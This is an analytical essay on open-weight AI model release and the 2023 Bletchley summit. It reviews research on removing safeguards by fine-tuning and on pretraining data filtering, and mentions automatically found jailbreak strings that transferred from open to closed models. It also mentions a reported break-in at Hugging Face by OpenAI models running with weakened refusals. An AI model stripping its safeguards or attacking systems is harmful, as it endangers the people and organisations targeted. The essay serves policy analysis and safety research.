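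A trial achieves more if other developers hold one too. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones on hacking skills by four to seven months, so defenders already have that long to prepare. If every developer of open models held a six-month trial, defenders would have roughly twice as long. If only one developer did, its competitors would publish similar models in the meantime, and it would lose customers without protecting many people. The government addressed its advice to individual companies and didn't discuss this problem.

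### Safeguards that stay in the weights

When the government wrote the guidance, there was little evidence that any safeguard could keep working after a model was openly released. There is now some evidence, mostly for one method.

The UK AI Security Institute divides the technical measures into those inside the model and those that come with it. A developer can publish a content filter alongside the weights, for example, but anyone can switch it off. Such filters are still useful because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated criminals and give honest businesses something to build on. Measures inside the model are harder to remove, but most are fragile too. Developers have tried to fine-tune models to resist later tampering, but in 2025 the institute judged that people could undo the existing methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

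The exception is filtering the training data. Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the weights. If the developer removes the relevant documents before pre-training, the model never learns what they contain, and a user would have to teach it that material from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with researchers from the AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the full dataset, and for the others they tried to remove text about biology that could help somebody make a weapon.

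Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched the documents for a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90% passed this check. A small AI model then checked whether the rest were actually about the unwanted topics. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8% of those used in the main part of training. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

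To measure the result, the researchers used multiple-choice questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Some of these were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model didn't see the options side by side.

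On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology. The researchers then fine-tuned them on biology papers to see how quickly they would catch up. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards the researchers had added after training.

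When the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the safeguards added after training also quickly stopped working, but the effect of filtering remained. This matters because most people who fine-tune an open model do not intend to make it dangerous, and may not notice if they do.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. Another type of safeguard helped with this, but none of their defences held up when they combined supplying the information with fine-tuning. Their models were small and not especially capable, and they tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from making a weapon. Filtering also seems to work for specific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing abuse, which a model can pick up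 from almost anywhere.

They also admitted that 300 million tokens is not a large amount of training, so computing power wouldn't stop a determined group. They thought the main obstacle might be finding enough good training material. They pointed out that the test questions and the accompanying collection of papers had cost more than $200,000 to make, even though that material was harmless.

Later results are less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of them from the AI Security Institute, studied models that predict the properties of proteins. These models are closely related to the biological design tools that had worried the government in 2023. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they report that leaving viral proteins out of the training data reduced the models' abilities with viruses, without much effect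 on other proteins. Filtering worked better on larger models. But fine-tuning restored the lost abilities, and they estimated that the computing would cost only about $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

Researchers also dispute why the *Deep Ignorance* models were so resistant. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and argue that filtering may have contributed little to their resistance.

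Some researchers are trying to go further than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that pushed the model away from the unwanted subject. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Teaching the subject to a model of 1 billion weights then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression makes the model somewhat worse at other things, but this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

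Another approach is to confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training and remove that part before release. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, the developer then has two models, a complete one for trusted users and a limited one for everyone else. A vaccine laboratory could use the complete model through an API while the public downloaded the limited one. Researchers have so far demonstrated this approach only with small models.

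The government had anticipated some of these problems. In its process on data controls, it warned that a model may work out information that the developer has removed from its training data. It therefore recommended data filtering as an additional layer of defence, alongside fine-tuning and content filters. Users can easily remove the other two layers from an open model, so its developer has to rely on data filtering much more than the government intended.

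Removing harmful material from the training data will probably help more with some dangers than with others. Knowledge about biological weapons depends partly on specific experimental results, which a developer can leave out. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and GLM-5.3's results suggest that the two are hard to separate. No developer could remove everything a model might use for fraud, since writing a convincing scam email requires little more than the ability to write.

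If the safeguards aren't good enough, the developer can still keep the weights to itself. The government only hinted at this option in 2023. Two years later, the UK AI Security Institute included "not deploying high-risk systems with open weights" in its list of measures, but it didn't define "high-risk" either.

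## Companies, campaigners and roundtables on open release

The UK government left developers to decide which models were too risky to publish. In the safety policies that companies released alongside the government's guidance, Meta defended open release, OpenAI said it shared its best weights with only one partner, and Google DeepMind didn't discuss the subject.

The press release of 27 October 2023 named six companies, but the UK government's page of policies lists a seventh, the chatbot start-up Inflection. MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, also counts seven in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). MIRI thought most of the government's requests were fine, but that company policies could not address some key priorities at all. Open release illustrates this problem, because a company can keep its own weights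 closed but cannot make its competitors do the same.

### Companies that kept their best weights private

OpenAI (2023) was the most direct. It shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, its technology partner, and gave everyone else access through an API. It presented this as a security measure and did not explicitly argue against open release, but its answer on misuse suggests an argument. OpenAI wrote that no amount of laboratory testing can predict all the ways people will abuse a model, so a developer needs to be able to detect new problems and respond quickly. A developer that has published the weights can't count on doing either.

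OpenAI also described a comparison with web search, which the DSIT discussion paper had found missing from the research. Before GPT-4's release, testers put the same questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to the model and to search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was not enough on its own to help someone acquire such a weapon, and that the main risk was that it could collect obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert. The information was already on the internet, as Zuckerberg had told Harris, but the model made it easier to get. OpenAI didn't say how many questions or testers were involved, so the result is hard to assess.

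Google DeepMind (2023) was considering sorting models into risk categories. For models in the riskier categories, it might track every deployment of the model and its derivatives so that it could roll them back. Nobody can do this once the weights are public, so the system would have ruled out open release for those models, though the company didn't say so. Google DeepMind also wanted security strong enough that dangerous models would not "irreversibly proliferate". Yet it had published the predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins for anyone to use, after consulting outside experts about the risks, which shows that a company can sometimes share a system's outputs widely without releasing anything riskier.

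Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* is a few sentences long and refers readers to a blog post for the details. That post appears to be Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, which compares advanced AI to critical infrastructure and recommends "two-party control", under which no employee can reach sensitive systems alone. It suggests that such measures could begin as voluntary arrangements and that governments might later make them compulsory. A law that required every developer of an advanced model to keep the weights secure would also forbid publishing them, even if nobody intended it to, unless it made an exception.

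Microsoft (2023) supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models. It also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, and the board had to approve either company's release of models above a certain capability level. But Microsoft and Amazon both offered Llama 2 to their cloud customers, so they stood to gain from both open and closed models. Microsoft (2024) advised a US government agency to judge the risk of public weights against existing systems, and to cultivate "a healthy and responsible open source AI ecosystem".

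Some of these companies have since published model weights, including OpenAI with gpt-oss and Amazon with Ergo, so their secrecy in 2023 is better understood as a decision about particular models than as general opposition to open release.

### Meta's defence of open release

Meta (2023) argued for openness under the heading about reporting faults after release. It said that thousands of outside developers can find a system's risks faster than one company can, and that they help to fix them. It added that openness lets academics, charities and others check that a model behaves as society expects. Meta pointed to the more than one thousand models and software frameworks it had released over the previous decade. Their non-commercial licences don't meet the strict definition of open source, but outsiders could still examine them.

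Meta's policy includes a good example of the benefits of open release. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used Llama 2 to test and improve their draft standard for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. They could do this without asking Meta to run anything for them.

Under the next heading, on monitoring models for misuse, Meta wrote only "See response above". That response lists ways to contact Meta: a page for technical problems, a form for risky output, a page for security bugs and an email address for licence violations. All of these rely on somebody reporting a problem, which a fraudster running Llama 2 on his own computer would not do.

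Meta had tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and wrote that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Publishing the model was reasonable if it gave almost no help even before Meta made it safer. But if the help became small only because of the mitigation, people could restore it by fine-tuning, as Harris said his team had done. Meta didn't publish enough in its policy to show which was the case.

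Meta's other safety work had a similar weakness. It had submitted its model for testing at a hacking convention, where more than 2,500 people tried to make chatbots misbehave, but such a test reveals little about what people could do after removing the safeguards. Meta had also filtered Llama 2's training data. Filtering is the most durable safeguard researchers have found for open models so far, but Meta described using it to exclude websites full of personal information, not material about weapons.

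Meta accepted that "Not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", although it didn't explain how it would recognise an inappropriate one. It also promised to treat the unreleased weights of frontier models as core intellectual property, restrict access to employees who needed it, and guard against insiders. One purpose of these measures was to prevent "unapproved release". Meta's LLaMA weights had leaked that spring. Meta's position in 2023 was therefore that the developer should decide case by case, with a strong presumption in favour of publishing.

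Meta later set out something closer to a test in its Frontier AI Framework, one of the twelve company safety policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the framework as mostly meaning that Meta won't release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. The commentary also finds loopholes. Meta measures danger by how much a model adds to existing resources such as textbooks and the internet, and it could avoid ever having to stop development by defining the planned deployment narrowly.

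In practice, Meta has moved closer to its competitors by making its 2026 model, Muse Spark, available only through an API. Meta has spent billions on AI and also has commercial reasons to charge for access, so the restriction doesn't show that it considered the model dangerous.

### The case for holding some models back

About a month before the summit, a group led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published the most detailed argument for limits on open release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that openness had so far done much more good than harm for most software and AI, but argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". They thought such a model might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences.

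*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* uses the term "highly capable" instead of "frontier" to include older models that could cause serious harm. The AI Safety Summit's scope left those models out.

The main argument in the report is about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software it usually helps defenders. Attackers can often find a flaw without seeing the code, so publishing the code gives them little. Once somebody reports the flaw, a programmer can usually fix it completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair to most users. Seger and colleagues thought each of these steps worked less well for AI:

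- Attackers gain more from publication, because the weights let them remove safeguards and train in new abilities.
- Developers often don't understand why a model misbehaves, so their repairs are slow and incomplete.
- The developer of an open model has no way to make people install a repair.

They added that a software update normally makes a program better for the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often stops it from doing something. An artist who uses an image generator to make nude pictures has a good reason to keep the old version after the developer blocks nudity, and so do people with much worse intentions.

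Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative because the balance will differ from model to model. Their comparison is also a little too favourable to software, because users of open-source software, as they noted, frequently fail to install updates. That failure is usually careless, though, whereas someone who misuses a model may avoid an update on purpose.

Running a released model cost far less than training one. Meta reported using 1,720,320 hours of processor time to train the largest Llama 2 model, which would cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million at $1 to $2 an hour. Running the finished model required two rented processors at about $2 an hour each. Running it continuously for a 30-day month would therefore have cost about $2,900 (720 hours × $4), less than 0.2% of the lowest estimate of its training cost. Running a model for millions of users costs far more, but an attacker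 looking for a single flaw in a power company's software doesn't need that capacity.

One of Seger and colleagues' examples supports arguments both for and against open release. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to search automatically for strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. Seger and colleagues cited this as evidence that publishing one model can expose weaknesses in others. But the researchers published what they found, so the companies behind the closed models could start working on defences. If no weights had been public, a less public-spirited group with stolen weights might have found the weakness first.

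### Other ways to get the benefits

Seger and colleagues divided the benefits of open release into three, and for each they suggested alternatives that they considered less risky.

| Benefit | How much open release helps | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Most with complex safety problems, less with simple bugs | Staged release, approved auditors, rewards for people who report faults |
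| Faster progress | Most with new applications, least with pushing the frontier | Research APIs, downloads for vetted partners, prizes for safety research |
| Spreading control over AI | Some, mainly over how people adapt models | Public participation in decisions, democratic boards, regulation |

Seger and colleagues admitted that the alternatives to open release have shortcomings. When OpenAI offered rewards for reporting faults in ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions, but few revealed anything its own testers had missed. And if a company chooses which researchers get access, it may favour friendly ones or control what they can study by limiting what they can see. They suggested that an independent body should handle requests for access, and named the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate.

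They were sceptical that open release would "democratise" AI, and distinguished four meanings of the word. Publishing weights helps more people to develop AI, and to a lesser extent to use it and profit from it. It does very little to give the public a say in how companies and governments manage the technology. People can also benefit from a system without having a copy. If a model can design both medicines and poisons, a supervised laboratory could run it and make the medicines available to everyone.

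This part of the argument is strong on what openness doesn't achieve, but weaker as a plan. Meta could publish Llama 2 in an afternoon, and a start-up in Nairobi could use it that evening. A research API with fair rules, or a democratic board inside an AI company, takes years to set up and requires companies to give up some control. A critic could reasonably ask to see these alternatives working before anyone restricts open release.

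Seger and colleagues recommended that governments oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, through tools such as liability law, licences and fines. They thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might be capable of extreme harm. As a forecast, this assumption was too early for biology, judging by Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. It looks more accurate for hacking, although GLM-5.3 came three years later. It was easier to defend as a precaution, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

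### The Mozilla statement

On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an open letter defending openness. About 150 people signed it, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* conceded that criminals can abuse open models and that badly prepared developers can deploy them, but said the same is true of proprietary technology. It said experience shows that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

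The letter is short and states principles without the detailed argument that Seger and colleagues give. Its appeal to experience relies on the comparison with software that they had disputed a month earlier. To answer them, the signatories would have needed to show that fixes to open models reach the people who use them, or that the benefits of scrutiny make up for the fixes that don't.

Each side criticised a position slightly different from the one the other held. Seger and colleagues thought most models should stay open and didn't want tight proprietary control of them all. The Mozilla signatories disagreed among themselves about how developers should manage and release open models, so signing the letter didn't commit anyone to publishing everything. Someone could consistently have agreed with both documents by favouring openness as the rule and delay for a few exceptional models.

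The main disagreement was over who should bear the burden of proof. Seger and colleagues wanted the developer of a highly capable model to assess the risks, including what people might do with it after fine-tuning, before deciding to publish it. The signatories thought it more dangerous for a few companies to hold the most important models and for outsiders to have to trust them. On this view, the people who want to restrict access should have to justify it.

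The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 gave the signatories a better example than any they had in 2023 of harm that keeping weights private did not prevent. The attacking models were closed, and OpenAI was running them with some of their refusals reduced for a test. According to *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem, while Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing which models were responsible.

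The incident is good evidence against relying on secrecy alone, but not evidence that publishing the weights would have been safer. Other people could then have run the same models without even OpenAI's incomplete supervision. There was also one identifiable company to hold responsible, which is often not the case with a modified open model.

### Who benefits from fear of open models

Critics of the summit accused the companies warning about open models of protecting their own profits. They feared regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies those rules are supposed to restrain.

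Licensing can favour large companies even when their warnings are sincere. If a government required a licence and £5 million of safety tests for each model, Microsoft would hardly notice the cost, but a start-up might have to spend most of its first investment on meeting it. If licence holders also had to be able to withdraw a faulty model, no open developer could comply.

Before the summit, ministers and officials consulted hundreds of people and organisations, with 24 events planned in all. The government's summary of these discussions included warnings that complicated rules could favour technology giants over smaller firms, and that the UK risked regulatory capture by large companies, often based abroad. Some participants saw open-source AI as a possible competitive advantage for the UK and expected most real-world uses of AI to rely on it. The government stressed that these were participants'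 views, not its policy or a consensus.

The companies' own policies give the accusation some support, since Microsoft favoured licensing and had a large stake in OpenAI's success. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't ask for restrictions on open release in their policies. Many people worried about open models were academics with no model to sell, and the merit of their arguments doesn't depend on OpenAI.

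Open release can serve a large company too. Seger and colleagues pointed out that when outsiders improve an open model, its developer can use their improvements in its own products for free, and can hire people who already know its tools. They thought this could strengthen the developer's position in the long run, although the immediate effect is to give others more influence. LeCun worked for Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, when he signed Mozilla's letter, so both sides included people whose employers stood to gain.

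A company's motive is a reason to check its evidence, but doesn't make the evidence wrong. The motive matters most when outsiders can't check, for example when a company says a competitor's open model is dangerous based on tests it won't publish. The best protection is independent testing, which was one of the jobs the government was planning to give its new AI Safety Institute.

### What the roundtables recorded

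On the first day of the summit, participants split into eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains a short summary of each, agreed with its chair. The government published the summaries as the summit's host and stated that they were not UK policy. They show what each chair was willing to record, but not who said it or how many agreed.

Open models come up in four of the eight:

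| Roundtable and chair | Open release in the brief? | What the summary records |
|---|---|---|
| 2: unpredictable advances (Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Yes | Openness helps transparency and research, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model |
| 6: national policy (Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI) | Yes | Nothing |
| 7: international action (Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment) | No | Open models can spread quickly between countries |
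| 8: the scientific community (Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser) | No | Scientists should discuss open and closed release calmly, and model size matters |

Roundtable 2 went furthest in its summary, which cites the permanence of open release as a cause for "particular concern" about misuse and calls for an open discussion of the risks and benefits. The concern is stronger given that participants also expected future models to keep surprising their creators, partly because people can connect them to other systems in more combinations than anyone can test beforehand. These views fit the government's advice to try reversible deployment first, but the summary doesn't include that recommendation.

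Roundtable 6's brief was to discuss policies for managing frontier AI, including "licensing, and approaches to open-source AI models". Its summary mentions neither licensing nor open-source models. It records that regulation and innovation should go "hand in hand", that governments need to understand frontier AI better and that they should work together. Almost any government could accept these points, whatever its view of open releases such as Llama 2.

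Someone probably did raise the subject despite the omission, since participants told reporters that the summit had discussed open source heavily. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who attended, said there was "no real consensus" at her roundtables. She compared the arguments for open source to saying that anyone can have a gun, but added that a ban would give all the power to the big companies. A chair who had to summarise such a disagreement in a few agreed sentences had an obvious reason to leave it out.

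At Roundtable 7, the point about borders was part of a prediction that many more countries would soon host frontier systems. Open release lets countries do this without training a model themselves, and it limits what one government can achieve alone. Yet the group didn't include a common approach to open release in its three priorities for the next 12 months, which were a shared understanding of capabilities, coordinated research and testing, and sharing the benefits of AI.

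According to the summary for Roundtable 8, scientists should discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", which suggests that some discussions had already become heated. The summary doesn't explain why model size matters. The likely reason is that larger models tend to be more capable and need more expensive hardware, so publishing a small one is usually less risky. Size is a rough guide to risk at any one time, but a limit that excluded dangerous models in one year could let them through a few years later. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and could have cost $450,000 by September 2022.

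The same group wanted developers to build AI systems with "non-removable off switches". This would be very hard to combine with open release, because the switch would have to survive fine-tuning and be difficult for users to bypass. The summary mentions off switches and open release in the same paragraph but doesn't connect them.

Roundtable 5, chaired by Michelle Donelan, didn't mention open models but may have been the most realistic about them. Its summary suggests that even if companies follow good safety policies, society might need extra measures to prepare for "a world in which proliferation of capable AI systems is the norm". Governments need that preparation whether they support or oppose open release.

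At the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit, Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, argued that open models reduce the danger of everyone depending on one company's system. She said people at recent party conferences had told her open source needed regulating but couldn't say what it was. Peter Cihon of GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing website, wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses of AI whether the model was open or closed. He also asked how much releasing a model openly would add to the risk. Regulating uses works well for a bank that screens loan applications with an open model, because the bank is easy to find, but much less well against an anonymous hacker who is already breaking the law.

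Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, was more favourable to open source than the government's papers. He told reporters that tiny start-ups had become billion-dollar companies within months by building on it, and that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way".

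## Why the Bletchley Declaration did not settle open weights

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) doesn't mention open model release, and the countries that signed it made no decision on the matter. The signatories were 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration is little more than a thousand words long and doesn't contain the terms "open source", "open model" or "weights". The word "open" appears only in a promise to contribute "in an open manner" to international discussions.

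The signatories included the US, France, China and the United Arab Emirates, all of which had developers that published model weights. The UK had raised open release in four papers the week before, but none was a statement of policy.

### The clauses that come closest

The signatories defined frontier AI almost exactly as the UK had for the summit. They were worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Declaration, which isn't binding, gave developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

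Several clauses could apply to open release, but its supporters and its critics can each read them their own way:

| Clause | Reading against open release | Reading for open release |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | A developer can't fully meet it after giving up control of the model | A developer can meet it by testing thoroughly before release |
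| They should use testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures" | Keeping the weights private may be an appropriate measure | Outsiders can test an open model more thoroughly |
| They should be transparent about plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities | Nobody can monitor private copies | Publishing the weights is itself a kind of transparency |
| Governance should be "pro-innovation and proportionate" | Limits on a few very dangerous models would be proportionate | Limits would hurt small firms that build on free models |
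| AI should be inclusive and help to bridge the digital divide | Poorer countries can get access through an API | Poorer countries can run and adapt models they couldn't afford to train |

The clause on monitoring is the most awkward for open developers, but the signatories only encouraged developers to be transparent about their plans. A company could comply by announcing that it planned to publish the weights and had no way to monitor them.

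The signatories also agreed, twice, that countries' approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government could therefore ban open release or subsidise it without breaking the agreement. This flexibility works well for many kinds of AI. If France allows employers to screen job applicants with AI and Germany doesn't, applicants in Germany still get the protection of German law. But the flexibility works badly for open weights, because people in a country that bans a model can download it from a country that allows it.

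### What the UK recorded as chair

In its own summary of the summit, published on 2 November, the UK government listed eight "more ambitious policies" that participants had discussed and would return to at later summits in South Korea and France. Open-source models were sixth on the list.

Most of the other entries contain at least the beginnings of a proposal. For example, participants suggested that developers might have to prove some models safe before deploying them, and that AI used in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off switch. The entry on open source records only that there was a debate, that open models might pose particular safety risks, and that they might also promote innovation and transparency.

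The suggestion about proving models safe could have greatly affected open release. Participants discussed "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment, possibly only above certain capability levels. A government that adopted this idea could put its strictest gate just before the weights are released, in line with the UK guidance on irreversible deployment. The UK did not connect the two entries in its summary.

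The list is good evidence that participants deliberately postponed the subject. It is weaker evidence of what the governments thought, because the UK wrote the summary as chair and the other countries did not sign it.

### The agreement on testing

On the second day of the summit, a smaller group agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the French start-up Mistral. The group wanted tests for risks to national security, safety and society, before and after deployment. The group did not mention open release, although Meta and Mistral both published model weights.

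A test after deployment is much less useful for an open model, because the testers can only warn people about what they find. The agreement also set no consequence for failing a test before deployment, so a company could fail one and still publish the weights.

Under the agreement, each government would ensure that models developed in its own country were tested, and would share the results, where this was safe, with countries where the model "will be deployed". For a model offered through an API, those could be the countries where the company offers its service, but an open model can end up anywhere. A government that found a dangerous ability in an open model would have to choose between warning every country and keeping the details from people who might exploit them.

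The testing statement does not name 18 of the 28 countries that had agreed the Declaration, including China and the UAE. Three of the 18, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, are EU members. The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese officials attended both days of the summit but weren't invited to a meeting on safety and security risks. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Oliver Dowden, the UK's deputy prime minister, had said it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries.

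There were diplomatic reasons to leave China out of the agreement, and China had few models near the frontier in 2023. But Chinese companies have since built most of the best open models, so the agreement does not include the country whose models it would most need to cover.

### What a leaked draft reveals

The best public evidence about the negotiations is a draft of the Declaration dated 16 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes several passages from it, none of which concerns open release. A clause on open release could appear elsewhere in the draft, but there is no evidence that anybody proposed one and then had to drop it.

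The quoted passages show that the negotiators made the text milder. In the draft, catastrophic harm could come from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models, which became their "most significant capabilities" in the final version. "Potentially dangerous" systems became "potentially harmful" ones. A warning that AI systems might try to increase their own influence became a vaguer reference to "unintended issues of control". If governments objected to the word "dangerous", they would probably have objected more to a sentence that affected particular companies' products.

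### Governments with different interests

The positions of several governments are well documented. That they kept open release out of the Declaration is an inference, though a plausible one.

China supported open release most explicitly. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published less than two weeks before the summit, calls for making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms". Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, repeated the call at Bletchley, as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters.

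The request was partly about American power. In the same paragraph of the initiative, the ministry opposed "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* interprets the passage as aimed at America's approach to technological competition, and notes that the timing was awkward because China's internet regulator had recently banned Hugging Face.

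China's support for open publication was qualified too. The ministry also wanted governments to test AI according to its level of risk, and developers to build systems that people can monitor and trace. Both are hard to do with weights anyone can copy. Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances, doubted at the summit that the open-source tradition could continue for large models. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he recalled how much his generation had gained from open-source operating systems, then asked how anyone could prevent misuse of powerful models that were open to everyone.

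France had money and a company at stake in open models. In June 2023, President Macron appeared with Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, to announce €40 million for open-source language models, according to OpenForum Europe. At Bletchley, the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that innovation must come before regulation and warned against a few private companies in a few countries controlling the technology. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister* reports that he also hoped for a "European OpenAI". OpenAI kept its best weights private, so the comparison suggests that France cared at least as much about having strong companies of its own as about openness.

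Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, says France signed the Declaration but resisted the way Britain and America framed the risks. An influential report by France's AI commission, published after the summit, largely dismissed those risks as hype and suggested they were being used to justify barriers against new competitors. Pouget thought France would have to convince other countries that it wasn't simply protecting its own companies.

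In September 2023 the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, published a large model, Falcon 180B, for research and commercial use. *Abu Dhabi's TII launches Falcon 180B model to boost generative AI development* (Sharma, 2023) quotes Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the council overseeing the institute, as saying that AI's impact on humanity "should not be controlled by a select few". The institute also expected the model to strengthen the UAE's position in AI. Giving a model away can win users and influence for a small country that can't easily compete with OpenAI for customers.

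The Declaration's plans for future work include more transparency from "private actors" developing frontier AI, but the government-backed institute that developed Falcon isn't obviously a private actor. This leaves a gap, because people can misuse Falcon's weights in the same ways as Meta's.

The US had not decided its policy on open weights when the summit began. President Biden had ordered a public consultation on the subject two days earlier, and his officials could hardly commit to a position before it had started. Milligan and Deutsch report that the European Commission wanted any agreement to fit EU legislation, but the EU was also still negotiating how its AI Act would treat open models.

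The governments at Bletchley would probably have rejected any sentence in favour of restricting open release. France, China and the UAE had each recently promoted openness, and the UK was divided, since Dowden wanted a very high bar for any restriction. But the UK would also have found it difficult to endorse open release, because its papers had just warned about it.

Disagreement doesn't fully explain the Declaration's silence on open weights, though. The UK's summary included a sentence that mentioned both the risks and the benefits without committing anyone to anything, and it is hard to see which government would have refused to sign a declaration containing it. The negotiators may have thought it wasn't worth the time, or nobody may have suggested it.

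### A text without details

The Declaration also omits many things that weren't controversial. Presumably no government at Bletchley favoured the theft of frontier model weights, yet the signatories didn't mention it. They also left out API access and licensing, and set no capability thresholds. Meyer found few firm commitments, which he attributed to the Declaration being the first of its kind and a compromise between rivals. The omission of open release is therefore weak evidence of a fight over it, because a text this general would probably have left it out anyway.

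The Declaration's scope made it easier to leave out open release, because most open models in 2023 fell outside the definition of frontier AI. Falcon 180B was one of the strongest, and its makers said it had beaten Llama 2 on various tests, but Llama 2 was weaker than the best closed models. A negotiator could reasonably have concluded that a clause on open release would apply to almost no existing models.

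The UK published a forecast that open models would stay behind the frontier, but there is no documentation that other governments relied on it or that it influenced the Declaration's wording. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, saw less of a gap. He considered open-source developers "really close" to companies at the frontier and thought they wouldn't follow the Declaration's guidelines. The signatories were also willing to discuss harms that no existing model could cause, so the lack of a frontier open model can't be the whole reason they left out open weights.

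The UK's papers gave the negotiators little guidance on open weights. The government had not set a level of risk above which developers should keep weights private, and it had stated that the papers weren't policy. The papers also came out late. According to Milligan and Deutsch, officials hoped to settle the Declaration's wording by 25 October, the day the discussion paper went online. The guidance with the most specific advice on open release came out two days later. British officials would have known what was in the papers, but most other delegations had little or no time to use them.

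Publishing the guidance earlier might not have changed much. The UK recorded that summit participants welcomed it, so they had no obvious objection to the material. But even with a clear threshold, negotiators would have had to add it to a text that contained no others.

### Disputed evidence and divided companies

The evidence on open release was disputed in the weeks before the summit. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to hold back some highly capable models, at least at first, while the signatories of Mozilla's letter thought secrecy was more dangerous. When it announced the discussion paper, the UK government acknowledged "a range of views" among experts about the risks of frontier AI in general. Governments at the summit backed a scientific report to assess the evidence, which gave them a reason to wait.

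Experts disagreed about catastrophic harm as well as about open models, but the signatories still addressed catastrophic harm by writing that there was "potential" for it. They could have written about open models in the same way. They may not have done so because, in 2023, a warning about open models would have been understood as a warning about Meta and a few others, whereas a general warning doesn't single anyone out. There is no direct evidence that this affected the text.

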